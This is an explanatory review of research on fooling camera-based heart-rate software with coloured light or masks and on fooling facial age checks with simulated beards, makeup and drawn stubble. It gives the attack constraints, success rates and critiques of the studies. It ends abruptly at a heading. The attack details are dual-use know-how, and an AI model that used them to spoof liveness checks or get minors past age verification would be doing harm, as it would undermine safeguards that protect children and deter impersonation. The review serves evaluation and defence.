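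The same sort of edit may have a harmless use. *Editing Physiological Signals in Videos Using Latent Representations*, a 2025 paper, links invisibly changing the heart rate in a video to protecting privacy, since anyone with a video of a face could otherwise try to extract the person's pulse.

### From edited pixels to a lamp

Unlike someone editing the video file, an attacker using a simple lamp can't colour each pixel separately or take light away, and usually doesn't know the subject's pulse from moment to moment. Speth and colleagues applied these limits to the digital attack in different combinations to see how much each one weakened it.

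To imitate a lamp that lights the whole face evenly, they averaged the gradient over all the pixels in each frame, so that every pixel changed by the same amount. This reduced the number of values an attacker can choose for each clip from 64 × 64 × 3 × 135 = 1,658,880 to 405, one for each colour in each frame. The success rate stayed at 99.9%. The attacker loses very little by treating every pixel alike, because RPNet relies on how the colour changes over time, and older methods already average over the skin. An even change should also survive cropping and shrinking.

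Next, the researchers allowed only increases in pixel values, because a lamp can't remove light. This didn't weaken the attack either when combined with the even change. A wave that swings between 0 and 1 has the same frequency as one that swings between −0.5 and 0.5, and the extra brightness doesn't affect the heart rate the software reads.

Not knowing the true pulse is a bigger handicap. An attacker who knows it can cancel it while adding a false one, but otherwise the false pulse has to be strong enough to mask it. Speth and colleagues used the colour changes from their earlier attacks to derive one colour oscillation that they could apply to everyone, at whatever speed the target heart rate required. Combined with the even change, this attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time, although its average distance from the target rose to 5 beats per minute. With all three constraints, the success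 rate was 92.9% and the average error against the true heart rate was 63 beats per minute.

Without an attack, the error on the DDPM videos is 2.09, which is the right figure to compare with that 63. The researchers instead use 0.06, which comes from a different set of videos, in which people barely moved.

### The test with coloured light

For the physical test, Speth and colleagues filmed four people while a small coloured lamp shone on their faces from just outside the frame. They recorded five two-minute videos of each person, one without the attack as a control and four with target heart rates of 40, 120, 200 and 300 beats per minute. The changes in the light were hard to see. The table gives errors in beats per minute, measured against a finger sensor.

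| Method | Average error without the attack | Average error with the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPNet | 0.06 | 26.90 | 29.8% |
| CHROM | 0.16 | 2.69 | 5.9% |
| POS | 0.07 | 102.82 | 93.0% |

RPNet resisted target heart rates of 40 and 300 but was vulnerable at 120 and 200. If all the successes came from those two rates, the attack worked about 60% of the time at them. Individual attacks mostly either worked completely or failed completely, as the simple model with two competing frequencies predicts. In a separate demonstration with a target of 180, the researchers moved the lamp closer to the face every 30 seconds. The estimate stayed correct until the lamp was close enough, then changed to the false rate.

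The researchers designed the light for RPNet, but it worked far better on POS, which has no trained weights, so the weakness isn't peculiar to neural networks. The size of the POS error is a little misleading, though. For a person with a pulse of 75, perfect attacks at the four targets would give errors of 35, 45, 125 and 225, or 107.5 on average. More than half of that comes from the target of 300, which is outside the normal human range and which any sensibly designed product would reject.

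CHROM did much better, probably in part because it filters out frequencies below 42 and above 240 beats per minute. Two of the four targets, 40 and 300, are outside that range. CHROM's error rose to 86.26 when Speth and colleagues removed the filter, and was 36.28 when they moved it to the end of the calculation. The filter's cut-offs can't be the whole explanation, because CHROM also partly resisted the targets inside the range. The ranking of the three methods is uncertain because there were only four subjects.

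A person who only wants a high reading can get one by exercising, so impersonation is a more plausible motive for faking a heart rate. Some face-recognition systems check for a pulse to tell a live person from a mask. Speth and colleagues therefore repeated the test on a 3D-printed mask, this time counting a success only if the estimate was within 2 beats per minute of the target. The attack succeeded 100% of the time against RPNet, 99.2% against POS and 75% against CHROM. A mask has no real pulse to interfere with the false one created by the light. However, the false waveform was noticeably weaker than one from a living face, and a better check might use that difference.

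### Flicker without an attacker

Ordinary flickering light can expose the same weakness. It adds a small rhythmic colour change to the face, and if the rhythm is within the range of human heart rates, software cannot easily distinguish it from a pulse.

Lamps on mains electricity flicker far too fast to look like a heartbeat directly, but a camera takes only a limited number of frames per second, and the mismatch can create a slow false rhythm:

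false frequency = |lamp frequency − k × frame rate|, where k is the whole number that makes the result smallest

A lamp on a 60-hertz supply flickers 120 times a second. Video shot at 30 frames per second doesn't show the flicker, because 120 is a multiple of 30 and every frame records the lamp at the same point in its cycle. If the camera slows by 1%, to 29.7 frames per second, the video appears to flicker at 120 − 4 × 29.7 = 1.2 cycles per second, the frequency of a pulse of 72 beats per minute. Mironenko, Kalinin and colleagues (2020), in *Remote Photoplethysmography*, raise the possibility of such a false signal but don't test it. They add that the filters cameras use against flicker might also suppress the real pulse.

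*Real-time Webcam Heart-Rate and Variability Estimation with Clean Ground Truth for Evaluation* (2020) reports that constant flicker from a computer monitor severely degraded heart-rate estimates, while dim light caused little trouble. *Biometric Signals Estimation Using Single Photon Camera and Deep Learning* gives an example of slower flicker, in which a driver's face brightens with every lamp in a tunnel. At 80 kilometres an hour, with a lamp every 15 metres, the face brightens 89 times a minute.

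The same paper proposes measuring the background as well and raising an alarm if it pulses strongly. *Remote Photoplethysmography in Real-World and Extreme Lighting Scenarios* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that uses the background as a reference for removing interference. Both methods suit light from tunnels and street lights, which also falls on the inside of the car. They would probably miss the lamp that Speth and colleagues used, which lit only a small area around the face.

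How much changing light matters depends heavily on the training data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Remote Physiological Signal Measurement under Dynamic Lighting Conditions at Night*, filmed 98 people in a blackout booth and varied the brightness and position of a desk lamp. Three networks trained only on videos with steady light were off by 15 to 22 beats per minute when both brightness and position varied. In a separate test, with changing light in the training data, the best network was off by 5.3 beats per minute. Resistance to one kind of interference evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to another, since CHROM, which had resisted the coloured light so well, was off by 19.2 beats per minute, the same as POS.

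Sunlight can erase the pulse signal in the camera, before any software can help, because a pixel already at the maximum value of 255 can't get brighter. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) recorded 48 drivers on real roads for *Pixel-wise Exposure for Highly Robust In-Vehicle Remote-PPG* and found an average error of 13.94 beats per minute with ordinary automatic exposure. Taking six exposures in quick succession and choosing the best one for each pixel reduced the error to 6.73, which is still large for a medical measurement.

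Published accuracy figures often leave out difficult filming conditions. *Seconds Matter* (Khan, Boda and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Swedish company Detectivio, reports an average error of 3.25 beats per minute for 15-second videos. The researchers avoided visible flicker while filming, then rejected videos with flicker, poor light, blur or too much movement, which left 199 of 289. Such screening is sensible if a product applies the same rules and asks the user to try again, but it is weak protection against an attack. The flicker check responds to average brightness differences of more than 2 grey levels, and the digital attack with added light changes values by at most 1.

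### Compression and skin tone

Video compression saves space by discarding fine colour detail that viewers won't miss, such as the slight colour changes caused by the pulse. Ben Ahmed (2026), in *Spatial Artifact Coherence Determines Codec Robustness in Patch-Based rPPG*, notes that one standard set of test videos uses about 218,000 kilobits per second, while cameras in hospitals, telehealth and cars use 85 to 1,500. The study compared 11 kinds of degraded video from 280 people. MPEG-4, an older format, stood out because its errors rose and fell together across the forehead, cheeks and chin, as a real pulse does. On one set of uncompressed videos converted to MPEG-4, most of Ben Ahmed's methods for comparing separate parts of the face were 5 to 12 beats per minute less accurate than CHROM. Raising the data rate from 85 to 500 kilobits per second did not remove the shared pattern.

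Compression might also erase a digital attack that changes pixels by one grey level, but Speth and colleagues didn't test that. Saving the file would also round the altered values to whole levels, and they don't describe a step that does this. The coloured light avoids the rounding problem because the camera records it along with the face.

Darker skin reflects less light, which makes the pulse harder to separate from noise. This may also make the software more likely to report a false rhythm instead of the pulse, although dark skin reflects less of the interfering light too, and Speth and colleagues give no results by skin tone. There is little evidence on how skin tone affects accuracy even without an attack. *SAMA* (2026), a test on five public datasets, found Fitzpatrick skin-type labels for only two people. The scale runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). The error was 5.51 beats per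 minute for the person with type III skin and 10.15 for the one with type IV, but their recording conditions also differed. Khan and colleagues recruited people with types V and VI at one centre, but technical problems in the recording room made all of that centre's videos unusable. All 48 of Wang and colleagues' drivers were Asian, with a narrow range of skin tones.

*A Skin-Tone-Aware Dual-Representation Remote Photoplethysmography Framework for Contactless Respiratory Rate Estimation* (2026) reports an error of 2.91 for type VI skin when training combined two datasets. This is encouraging, but the figure is for breathing rate, not heart rate.

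### What US regulators have cleared

Companies already sell this kind of software as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put it in Class II, which requires special safeguards, on 26 March 2021 and later wrote the decision into federal regulations (FDA, 2023). The FDA's *TPLC* database lists seven manufacturers with authorised software for measuring pulse or breathing by camera. One of the latest products is SmartSpectra from Presage Technologies, which the FDA cleared on 18 June 2026 (FDA, 2026).

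Innolitics' *PanopticAI Vital Signs (1.6.1-22)* (2026) contains the clearance documents for a phone and tablet app for healthcare professionals, cleared on 21 May 2026. The app is cleared only for spot checks on adults aged 18 to 60 who are sitting still and don't need critical care, and its results must not direct treatment on their own. Its stated accuracy for pulse is within 3 beats per minute for rates between 50 and 130. The targets of 200 and 300 in the physical test fall outside that range and would be easy to flag, but a reading of 120 would look like an ordinary fast pulse.

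FDA rules require clinical data that represent the intended users, and consistent results across the range of video quality expected in use. In the clinical study in the 2026 summary, 17 of the 73 participants had skin types V or VI, but the study tested breathing rate, the newly added function. According to the summary, the app performed consistently in bench tests under "representative indoor lighting conditions." The summary gives no error figures for those tests and describes none with flickering or deliberately altered light. PanopticAI also tested cybersecurity because the app sends data to a cloud server, but a secure connection can't correct a false pulse already on the face when the camera recorded it.

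## Making minors look adult with simulated cosmetics

A teenager can get past an age check with ordinary makeup, without computing a perturbation or setting up a coloured lamp. Euronews (2026) reported on research by Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, in which a mother described catching her 12-year-old son with an eyebrow pencil. He had drawn a moustache on his face, and a platform's age check had estimated that he was 15. Nobody knows how often this works. AVPA, the trade body for age-check companies, points out in its *Response to Internet Matters report* that the stories about drawn facial hair come only from focus groups.

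In *Can a Teenager Fool an AI?*, Shen, Duong and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to add beards, grey hair, makeup and wrinkles to photographs of young people, and had eight models estimate each person's age before and after. With all four changes, 59% to 83% of the faces that a model had first classified as minors were classified as adults. The beard results are fairly convincing for a simulation, but the makeup results are harder to trust because some of the effect may come from the editor and from the way the researchers counted.

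### How the researchers edited the faces

The 329 photographs show 168 minors aged 10 to 17 and 161 adults aged 18 to 21. They come from the same eight public collections as the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, and some of the same people worked on both studies. Shen and colleagues imagine an attacker with no technical knowledge, less than $30 to spend and about ten minutes to prepare. They didn't want to put cosmetics on real children, so they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Google's image-editing model, written instructions to add them to the photographs.

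The researchers told the editor to add a realistic full beard with a little grey in it for the beard edit, and to make the hair a natural-looking silver-grey for the hair edit. In both cases, they told it to leave the rest of the face alone. They requested mature foundation, blush and contouring that "adds apparent age" for the makeup edit, and the lines of a 35- to 50-year-old for the wrinkle edit, but did not tell the editor to preserve anything in either case. The makeup edit was therefore the least restricted in how else it could change the face, and its instruction included the result the researchers were testing for.

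Editing a picture four times in a row would have damaged it, so the researchers built each combined picture from the four separate edits. They ranked the edits in the order beard, grey hair, wrinkles, makeup. At each pixel p, a program picked the highest-ranked edit that had changed the pixel by more than 15 grey levels, and applied that edit's change:

combined(p) = original(p) + [edited(p) − original(p)]

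The original values cancel, so the program copies the pixel from the chosen edit. Because makeup comes last, it appears only where no other edit made a clear difference.

Five of the eight models are specialised age estimators and three are general vision-language models: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-Nano. The specialised model with the lowest error is Custom-Best, a combination of several networks. Shen and colleagues cite the earlier benchmark as its source, but Ren and colleagues don't describe it there, so it is unclear whether Custom-Best was trained on pictures from the same collections, which would make its error misleadingly low.

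### What the conversion rate counts

Shen and colleagues use two main measures. With f(x) as the estimate for the original picture and f(T(x)) as the estimate for the edited one, the mean shift over n faces is

mean shift = (1/n) × Σ [f(T(xᵢ)) − f(xᵢ)]

The attack conversion rate covers only the faces that the model first read as under 18, and gives the share of them that it reads as 18 or over after the edit:

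attack conversion rate = (number of faces with f(x) < 18 and f(T(x)) ≥ 18) / (number of faces with f(x) < 18)

For an age check, the conversion rate (the share of faces whose estimated age moves from under 18 to 18 or over) matters more than the mean shift in estimated age. Edits with different mean shifts can have the same conversion rate. Suppose a model first estimates one face's age as 12 and another's as 17. An edit that adds four years to both estimates has a mean shift of four years and a conversion rate of 50%. An edit that takes a year off the first and adds a year to the second has a mean shift of zero and the same conversion rate.

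This measure of attack success doesn't take true age into account. If a model estimates a 19-year-old's age as 17 before the edit and 20 after it, the attack counts as a success even though the second estimate is more accurate. The flip rate that Sarridis and colleagues used in their later test of drawn overlays avoids this problem by counting only true minors.

The rate also leaves out minors whom the model classified as adults before any editing. Custom-Best classified 108 of the 329 unedited faces as minors. The set contains 168 minors, so at least 60 of them passed as adults. The older network DEX classified only 57 of the faces as minors, so at least 111 minors passed as adults.

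Shen and colleagues call the rate "population-agnostic" and say it allows direct comparison between studies with different mixes of ages. That seems wrong, because the rate depends on how close the first estimates are to 18, though not directly on the ratio of minors to adults. A test set of 17-year-olds would give a much higher rate than a set of 11-year-olds, with the same model and the same beard.

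### Beards, and all four changes together

The beard had the largest effect of any single change. Depending on the model, it shifted the estimates for 28% to 69% of the faces from minor to adult and raised the average estimate by 1.6 to 5.1 years. For the specialised models, most of the faces that crossed the threshold went from an estimate of 13–17 to one of 19–28. A jump that large would sometimes get a minor past even a buffer age, a threshold set several years above the legal one.

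Grey hair raised the specialised models' estimates by only 0.3 to 1.4 years, but the general models' estimates by 3.0 to 5.2. Shen and colleagues suggest that the general models rely more on hair colour, while the specialised ones may rely mainly on the texture and shape of the face. Wrinkles added about 1.5 years on average and converted between 19% and 34%.

The results for all four edits cover 286 pictures, because the editor failed to produce at least one edit for each of the other 43. The number of faces in the table that stayed below 18 was calculated from the published rates.

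| Model | Average error on unedited faces (years) | Faces first read as minors | Of these, still under 18 after the edit | Conversion rate (95% interval) | Mean shift (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiVOLO | 4.35 | 92 | 25 | 73% (63–81) | +6.3 |
| Custom-Best | 2.71 | 77 | 19 | 75% (65–84) | +7.2 |
| Herosan | 6.47 | 58 | 19 | 67% (54–78) | +11.8 |
| MiViaLab | 6.16 | 68 | 25 | 63% (51–74) | +5.9 |
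| DEX | 5.98 | 41 | 7 | 83% (69–92) | +6.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.05 | 80 | 32 | 60% (49–70) | +5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.23 | 85 | 25 | 71% (60–79) | +9.3 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 3.90 | 64 | 26 | 59% (47–71) | +8.5 |

The mean shift across the eight models was 7.7 years. Makeup added only about 0.1 years to the 7.6 that the other three changes produced together, partly because it ranked last.

Custom-Best had the lowest error of the eight models on ordinary photographs, 2.71 years, but also the second-highest conversion rate, so accuracy gave no protection. The 286 pictures include 133 minors. Even if all 19 of the faces that stayed under 18 were minors, the other 114 minors (86%) were read as adults either before the edit or after it, so a teenager could choose whichever version of their face passed as adult.

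The same calculation gives at least 76% for Gemini 3 Flash, the best result, and at least 95% for DEX. It also changes the ranking. GPT-5-Nano has the lowest conversion rate, and Shen and colleagues call it the most robust model, but Gemini 3 Flash still estimated more of the faces as under 18 after the edits. GPT-5-Nano had already classified more of the unedited faces as adults, which left fewer to convert.

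Shen and colleagues advise against "DEX-style models with coarse age binning". DEX was the weakest model here, but coarse binning can't be the reason. According to Ren and colleagues, DEX sorts faces into 101 age classes, about one per year, and averages over them.

Fifteen- to seventeen-year-olds were the most vulnerable, because the software's estimates of their ages are already close to 18 before any change, and a small increase is enough to make them pass as adults. A 10- to 12-year-old whose estimated age rises by five years is usually still classified as a minor, and a single change rarely made children of that age pass as adults. With all four changes combined, the rate of passing as an adult was high even among 13- and 14-year-olds.

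### Makeup that leaves the average where it was

Makeup changed the average age estimate by only 0.05 years, yet it made the models classify as adults 29% to 49% of the faces they had first classified as minors. On the general models, grey hair added about four years to the average estimate but converted 30% of these faces to adults, compared with 36% for makeup. Herosan had the highest conversion rate for makeup, 49%, even though makeup lowered its average estimate by 0.6 years.

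Shen and colleagues conclude from the distribution of the shifts that makeup selectively pushes age estimates near the threshold from just under 18 to just over it. The estimate moved by no more than three years in 74% of model-face pairs, but jumped upwards in 11%, by 5.9 years on average. The initial estimates for the faces that jumped averaged 15.9.

These percentages leave about 15% of the pairs, whose estimates presumably fell by more than three years. If the 74% in the middle averaged no change, that 15% must have fallen by about four years on average for the overall mean change to be 0.05. So at least as many faces seem to have been judged clearly younger as clearly older. The conversion rate doesn't reflect this because it counts only changes from minor to adult. Shen and colleagues don't report how many faces went from adult to minor.

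An alternative explanation is that editing the picture again scatters the estimates, up for some faces and down for others, without any particular tendency to add years. The following example isn't from the paper. Suppose that an edit adds a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ to each estimate. The chance that a face first read as a minor crosses the threshold is then

chance of crossing = 1 − Φ((18 − f(x)) / σ)

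where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 3 years, a face first read as 16.5 has to gain 1.5 years, or half a standard deviation, and will do so about 31% of the time. The chance is 43% for a face first read as 17.5, 16% for one read as 15, and 5% for one read as 13. A face first read as 19.5 falls below 18 just as often as the face at 16.5 rises above it, so the mean shift is zero.

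Three years is a realistic figure, since a bell curve with 74% of its values within three years of zero has a standard deviation of 2.7 years. Estimates also vary that much without any editing. When NIST tested six algorithms on a staff member, the estimates changed if he altered his expression or put on glasses, and they varied by a few years from one frame of a phone video to the next. The agency's main report on age estimation, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, now treats this variation as a separate measure of performance.

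The method of counting also biases the conversion rate, because it starts with faces that a model estimated to be under 18, and some of those estimates were low only by chance. For those faces, a second estimate from a slightly different picture will tend to be higher, whatever the edit was meant to do. This would also explain why the faces that jumped had fairly low first estimates. In any case, a set of people aged 10 to 21 includes many faces near the threshold, so an average of 15.9 is weak evidence of a special effect there.

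However, symmetric scatter can push a face from below 18 to above it at most half the time. All eight makeup results are below 50%, so scatter could in principle produce them. The combined edit is above 50% for every model, and so is the beard for most of the specialised ones. Since those results also come with mean shifts of several years, they must be mostly real effects of the edits.

### The missing control

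The researchers didn't run a control edit, in which the editor processes the same photograph without adding anything, so they can't separate the effect of makeup from the effect of editing. Image editors do make changes that nobody asked for. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three editors with downloadable weights on 84 portraits and 20 instructions. None of the instructions mentioned skin colour, but two general models scored the skin as lighter in 62% to 71% of the edited pictures. Human raters saw the same tendency less strongly.

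The lightening affected 72% to 75% of the pictures of Indian and Black people and 44% of the pictures of white people, so a control edit would have to be tested on people from different groups. Seo and colleagues didn't test Google's editor. Their instructions, such as showing the person as a cleaner or a politician, also called for bigger changes than makeup. Still, an editor that can lighten skin without being asked can probably also smooth or sharpen it, and either could change an age estimate.

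Grey hair on the specialised models is the closest thing to a control in the data. Those pictures went through the same editor, and the mean shift was small. The conversion rate was 13% to 26%, which includes any effect of the hair itself. If editing alone explained the makeup result, makeup should have converted about as many faces as grey hair. Across the five specialised models, makeup converted 39% of faces and grey hair converted 20%.

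This suggests that makeup affected the age estimates beyond the general effect of the editor. But the makeup edit also redraws the skin of the whole face, while the editor was instructed to preserve the skin in the hair edit, so the two edits may not spread the estimates equally. A real effect of makeup could also go in both directions, raising the estimated age of some teenagers and lowering that of others.

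Research on real makeup gives the researchers' explanation some support. *DIFFCLEAN* (Gavas, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier findings that people tend to overestimate the age of younger people wearing makeup and underestimate that of older people wearing it. Twenty-year-old women looked older with full makeup, and women of 40 and 50 looked younger. A teenager who already looks 16 might well look a couple of years older with makeup. If so, the estimates for nearly everyone in the set of 10- to 21-year-olds should have risen at least a little, but the specialised models' average estimate fell by 0.3 years.

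Much of this would be easy to settle. Counting the faces that went from adult to minor requires only the predictions, which Shen and colleagues plan to release. Running the editor several times on each face, with and without the makeup instruction, would show how much the estimates vary by chance. If makeup reliably adds years to 16-year-olds, a platform could train its model on faces with makeup. But if any small change to the picture shifts the estimates unpredictably, a teenager can keep taking selfies until one passes, so the platform needs to limit attempts.

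### Whether general models resist better

Shen and colleagues report lower conversion rates for the general models (59% to 71%) than for the specialised ones (63% to 83%) when all four changes are present. They call this only a trend because the ranges overlap and they ran no statistical test, but their numbers make even a trend doubtful.

In the table of results, the three general models initially classified 80, 85 and 64 faces as minors, 229 in total, and the rates imply that 146 of these (64%) were classified as adults after the simulated cosmetics were applied. A figure in the same paper instead gives 146 of 209, or 70%. For the five specialised models, the table and the figure agree almost exactly, at 241 conversions out of 336 or 335, or 72%. The general models' conversion rate was therefore either eight or two percentage points lower than that of the specialised models.

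The figure's other totals for general models don't fit either. Before any editing, the three models classified faces as minors 330 times in total. The editor failed to add grey hair to three pictures, which could remove at most nine of those results, so the figure should have at least 321, but it has 313. One possible explanation is that a general model sometimes gave no usable age for an edited picture. If the table counted those cases as failed attacks and the figure left them out, the numerators would match but the denominators would differ, as they do for the combined edit, and the 70% would be the fairer number.

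Even the eight-point gap would only just pass the usual test for statistical significance, and that test would wrongly treat several models' readings of the same face as independent.

When each change was applied alone, general models resisted the beard much better than the others did (33% converted against 56%), a gap too large for the uncertain totals to explain. They did worse on grey hair (30% against 20%) and about the same on makeup and wrinkles. A platform that switched to a general model might mostly change which disguise works best.

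### From edited pictures to real faces

The editor drew realistic beards that matched the lighting and the face, and no one in the study wore a physical one. A $30 costume beard might work less well or just as well. Shen and colleagues say they left out changes a human reviewer would notice, but anyone would notice a full, greying beard on an 11-year-old. They also gave beards to girls and didn't report results by sex.

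An age check that uses live video might catch a disguise. AVPA argues that credible liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera, shouldn't accept a drawn moustache, and it blames poor implementations where the trick works. But a teenager in a false beard is a real person, so the software would also have to look for disguises.

The editor's failures may have biased the results. It failed to add a beard to 22 pictures, 86% of which showed minors, and failed to make the combined edit to 43, 81% of which showed minors, although minors make up only 51% of the set. Shen and colleagues infer that the true conversion rates could be higher, because most of the missing faces were minors', and the attack is meant for minors. The true rates seem at least as likely to be lower, because an editor that avoids altering children will probably reject the youngest-looking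 faces most often, and those are the hardest to make look adult.

The samples are also small. The rate for DEX is based on 41 faces, and its 95% interval runs from 69% to 92%. The intervals don't include variation between runs of the editor, which the researchers didn't measure. All the edits came from one Google product, and Google also made two of the eight models that evaluated them.

Several of the researchers, including the first and last listed, work at a company called Reality Inc. Simiao Ren, listed last, also led the earlier benchmark from Scam.AI. These connections make an independent replication more valuable, but they aren't a reason to dismiss the results.

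The idea of fooling age estimation software with makeup predates Shen and colleagues' paper, which they describe as the first systematic study of cosmetics as a deliberate attack on such software. In *Impact of Facial Cosmetics on Automatic Gender and Age Estimation Algorithms*, Chen, Dantcheva and Ross (2014) considered women who use makeup to look older or younger, and concluded that it could confuse the software. Gavas and colleagues report that the average error in that research reached 5.84 years, and that lip makeup had the least effect and full-face makeup the most. Shen and colleagues add a count of changed decisions, and also cover beards and grey hair.

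No one seems to have published a test of the same four changes on newer general models. Imgrund and colleagues tested Gemma 4, released in April 2026, but not with cosmetics. They found that the tendency to recognise celebrities did not weaken in larger or newer models. On a collection without celebrities, Gemma 4's errors fell into two clusters, and the researchers suspect that the model was guessing who some of the people were. A beard could affect such guesses in ways that tests on specialised models wouldn't predict.

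## Drawn stubble and lipstick as a test of age estimators

An image editor may change more of a face than its instructions ask for, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the age estimate. Sarridis and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using a simple drawing program. They added stubble, a moustache, lipstick or eye makeup to photographs of children and counted how often seven models estimated an age of 13 or over. On average, stubble moved about a fifth of the children past that threshold, but the results for individual models ranged from almost none to more than 60%.

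### Four drawings on each face

The program finds landmarks on the face, such as the outline of the lips, and draws the same shape in the same position relative to them every time. The pixels outside the drawing don't change, so the two pictures in each pair differ in only one cue. The drawings look artificial. The researchers wanted marks like those a child could make with a marker or ordinary cosmetics, not a convincing disguise.

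The photographs come from three public collections. UTKFace gives exact ages, and the children tested from it were 6 to 12. FairFace gives only age ranges, and the researchers used its 3–9 group, who are well below the threshold. From Adience they used the ranges 4–6 and 8–13. The 8–13 range includes 13-year-olds, who are old enough to pass, so a few of the errors counted there may be correct answers.

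Three of the models are specialised age estimators: MiVOLO, ViT-Age and a network named FairFace after the collection its developers trained it on. SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP2 began as networks that match pictures with captions, and a developer later adapted them to sort faces into age groups. The last two, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6, are general vision-language models from 2025 and 2024, so they are old by current standards. MiVOLO normally uses the body as well as the face but had only faces here, so the results may understate how well it would perform in a product that films more of the person.

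The main measure is the flip rate, the share of correctly classified children whom a model classifies as old enough after the change:

flip rate = (number of children with f(x) < 13 and f(T(x)) ≥ 13) / (number of children with f(x) < 13)

The attack conversion rate leaves out children who pass as old enough without any disguise. MiVOLO classified 22.7% of the FairFace children as 13 or over without a disguise, and 70.2% with drawn stubble.

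### How often the drawings worked

Stubble had an average flip rate of 20.8% across the seven models and three collections, compared with 9.9% for lipstick, 4.8% for eye makeup and 2.5% for the moustache. The highest single flip rate was 61.4%, for MiVOLO with stubble on the FairFace children, whose estimated ages rose by 8.6 years on average.

These averages depend heavily on one or two models. MiVOLO's flip rate for stubble averages 55% over the three collections, and without it the overall figure drops from 20.8% to about 15%. SigLIP2's flip rate for lipstick averages 28%, compared with about 7% for the other six models. A platform would therefore learn little from the average and would need to test the model it uses.

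The flip rate also counts only children whose classification changed from correct to incorrect. The moustache flipped 2.5% of the correctly classified children, but the share of all children classified as under 13 stayed at 87.9%, so about as many must have moved the other way. The moustache can therefore serve as a rough substitute for the control edit that Shen and colleagues lacked, because it suggests how many faces cross the threshold when a drawing barely changes the average estimate. Eye makeup had a similarly small effect, lowering the average estimate by 0.2 years and the share of children classified correctly by 1.1 percentage points.

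MetaCLIP2 is an extreme example. Eye makeup raised the share of FairFace children it classified correctly from 71.2% to 80.0%, although the flip rate of 3.3% alone would suggest a small success for the attacker. For every child the makeup got past the check, it stopped four or five others who would have passed without it.

Drawn stubble reduced the share of children classified correctly by 16.8 percentage points and raised the average age estimate by 2.9 years. Drawn lipstick reduced the share by 7.2 points and raised the average estimate by 1.6 years. The program that adds the stubble and lipstick changes nothing else in the picture, so these effects must come from the drawings.

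More realistic facial hair worked better. Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test with Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator that can repaint part of a photograph. The flip rate was 36.3% for generated beards and 15.7% for generated moustaches. Repainting could again have side effects, but generated lipstick had a flip rate of 8.8%, slightly lower than drawn lipstick, so the generator alone probably doesn't explain the results for beards. The generated beards may also have been fuller than the drawn stubble, so the comparison may partly reflect the amount of hair as well as its realism.

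### Similar errors, different resistance

The table shows the results for UTKFace, the only one of the three collections with exact ages. The average errors come from a separate set of 1,000 unedited faces, half aged 6 to 12 and half aged 14 to 20.

| Model | Average error (years) | Children read as under 13 before the drawing | Flip rate, stubble | Mean shift, stubble (years) | Flip rate, lipstick |
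|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 3.0 | 98.0% | 7.3% | +1.5 | 3.4% |
| FairFace | 3.2 | 83.7% | 19.0% | +1.8 | 6.9% |
| ViT-Age | 3.3 | 84.9% | 37.3% | +4.1 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3.3 | 96.2% | 16.5% | +3.3 | 10.7% |
| MiVOLO | 3.8 | 80.4% | 61.0% | +7.1 | 13.2% |
| SigLIP2 | 8.1 | 70.7% | 21.0% | +2.0 | 39.5% |
| MetaCLIP2 | 8.8 | 67.7% | 23.6% | +1.5 | 17.7% |

ViT-Age and LLaVA-1.6 have nearly the same average error, but drawn stubble flipped the classification from minor to adult for 37.3% of the children with ViT-Age and 7.3% with LLaVA-1.6. Someone comparing the two on accuracy alone would miss this difference. SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP2 have average errors of more than eight years, yet stubble flipped a smaller share of their classifications than of ViT-Age's.

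A model can have a low flip rate because the drawing changes its estimates only slightly or because its original estimates were far below the threshold. Stubble added 3.3 years to Qwen2.5-VL's estimates and only 1.8 to FairFace's, yet Qwen2.5-VL had the lower flip rate. Its original estimates were probably further below 13, since it classified 96.2% of the children correctly in the unedited images. LLaVA-1.6 seems to have both smaller changes and lower original estimates than ViT-Age.

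A model can also resist these attacks because it underestimates age. If it estimated everyone as three years too young, its average error would be 3.0 years, and its estimates for younger children would be hard to push past 13. It would also turn away every 14- and 15-year-old. Sarridis and colleagues don't report how many teenagers above the limit each model wrongly refused, so it is unclear whether LLaVA-1.6 recognises fake stubble or just tends to estimate low. They suggest that its training data or design might explain its resistance, but they didn't test either.

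### Why a model trusts a beard

Facial hair is only one of many shortcuts that neural networks learn. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a network that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach, because grass was a good enough clue in the training pictures. They also describe software for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token in the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

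An ordinary accuracy test can't expose such shortcuts, because its pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, where the shortcut gives the right answers. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, because it had learned their positions. The drawings on children's faces serve the same purpose as moving the shapes, since ordinary photo collections contain hardly any six-year-olds with stubble.

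Facial hair is an unusual shortcut because it is real evidence of age. Grass doesn't make an animal a cow, but puberty does make facial hair grow, so a model that ignored beards would lose useful information about honest users. In terms of probability, seeing stubble should change the odds that someone is old enough as follows:

new odds = old odds × (share of people aged 13 or over with stubble) / (share of under-13s with stubble)

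To illustrate the size of the effect with invented figures, suppose that 10% of the older group have stubble and only 0.01% of the younger group do. Stubble then multiplies the odds that someone is in the older group by 1,000, so a model is right to treat it as near proof of age. If 2% of the under-13s who try to open an account draw it on, stubble multiplies those odds by only five, even though the older users look the same as before. A model trained on ordinary photographs has learned the first ratio and could not have learned the second from them.

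Lipstick is a weaker sign of age than a beard because it depends more on custom than on biology, and a child can wear real lipstick. A drawn beard might look drawn, which would give the model evidence that real lipstick doesn't.

### What real makeup did in 2014

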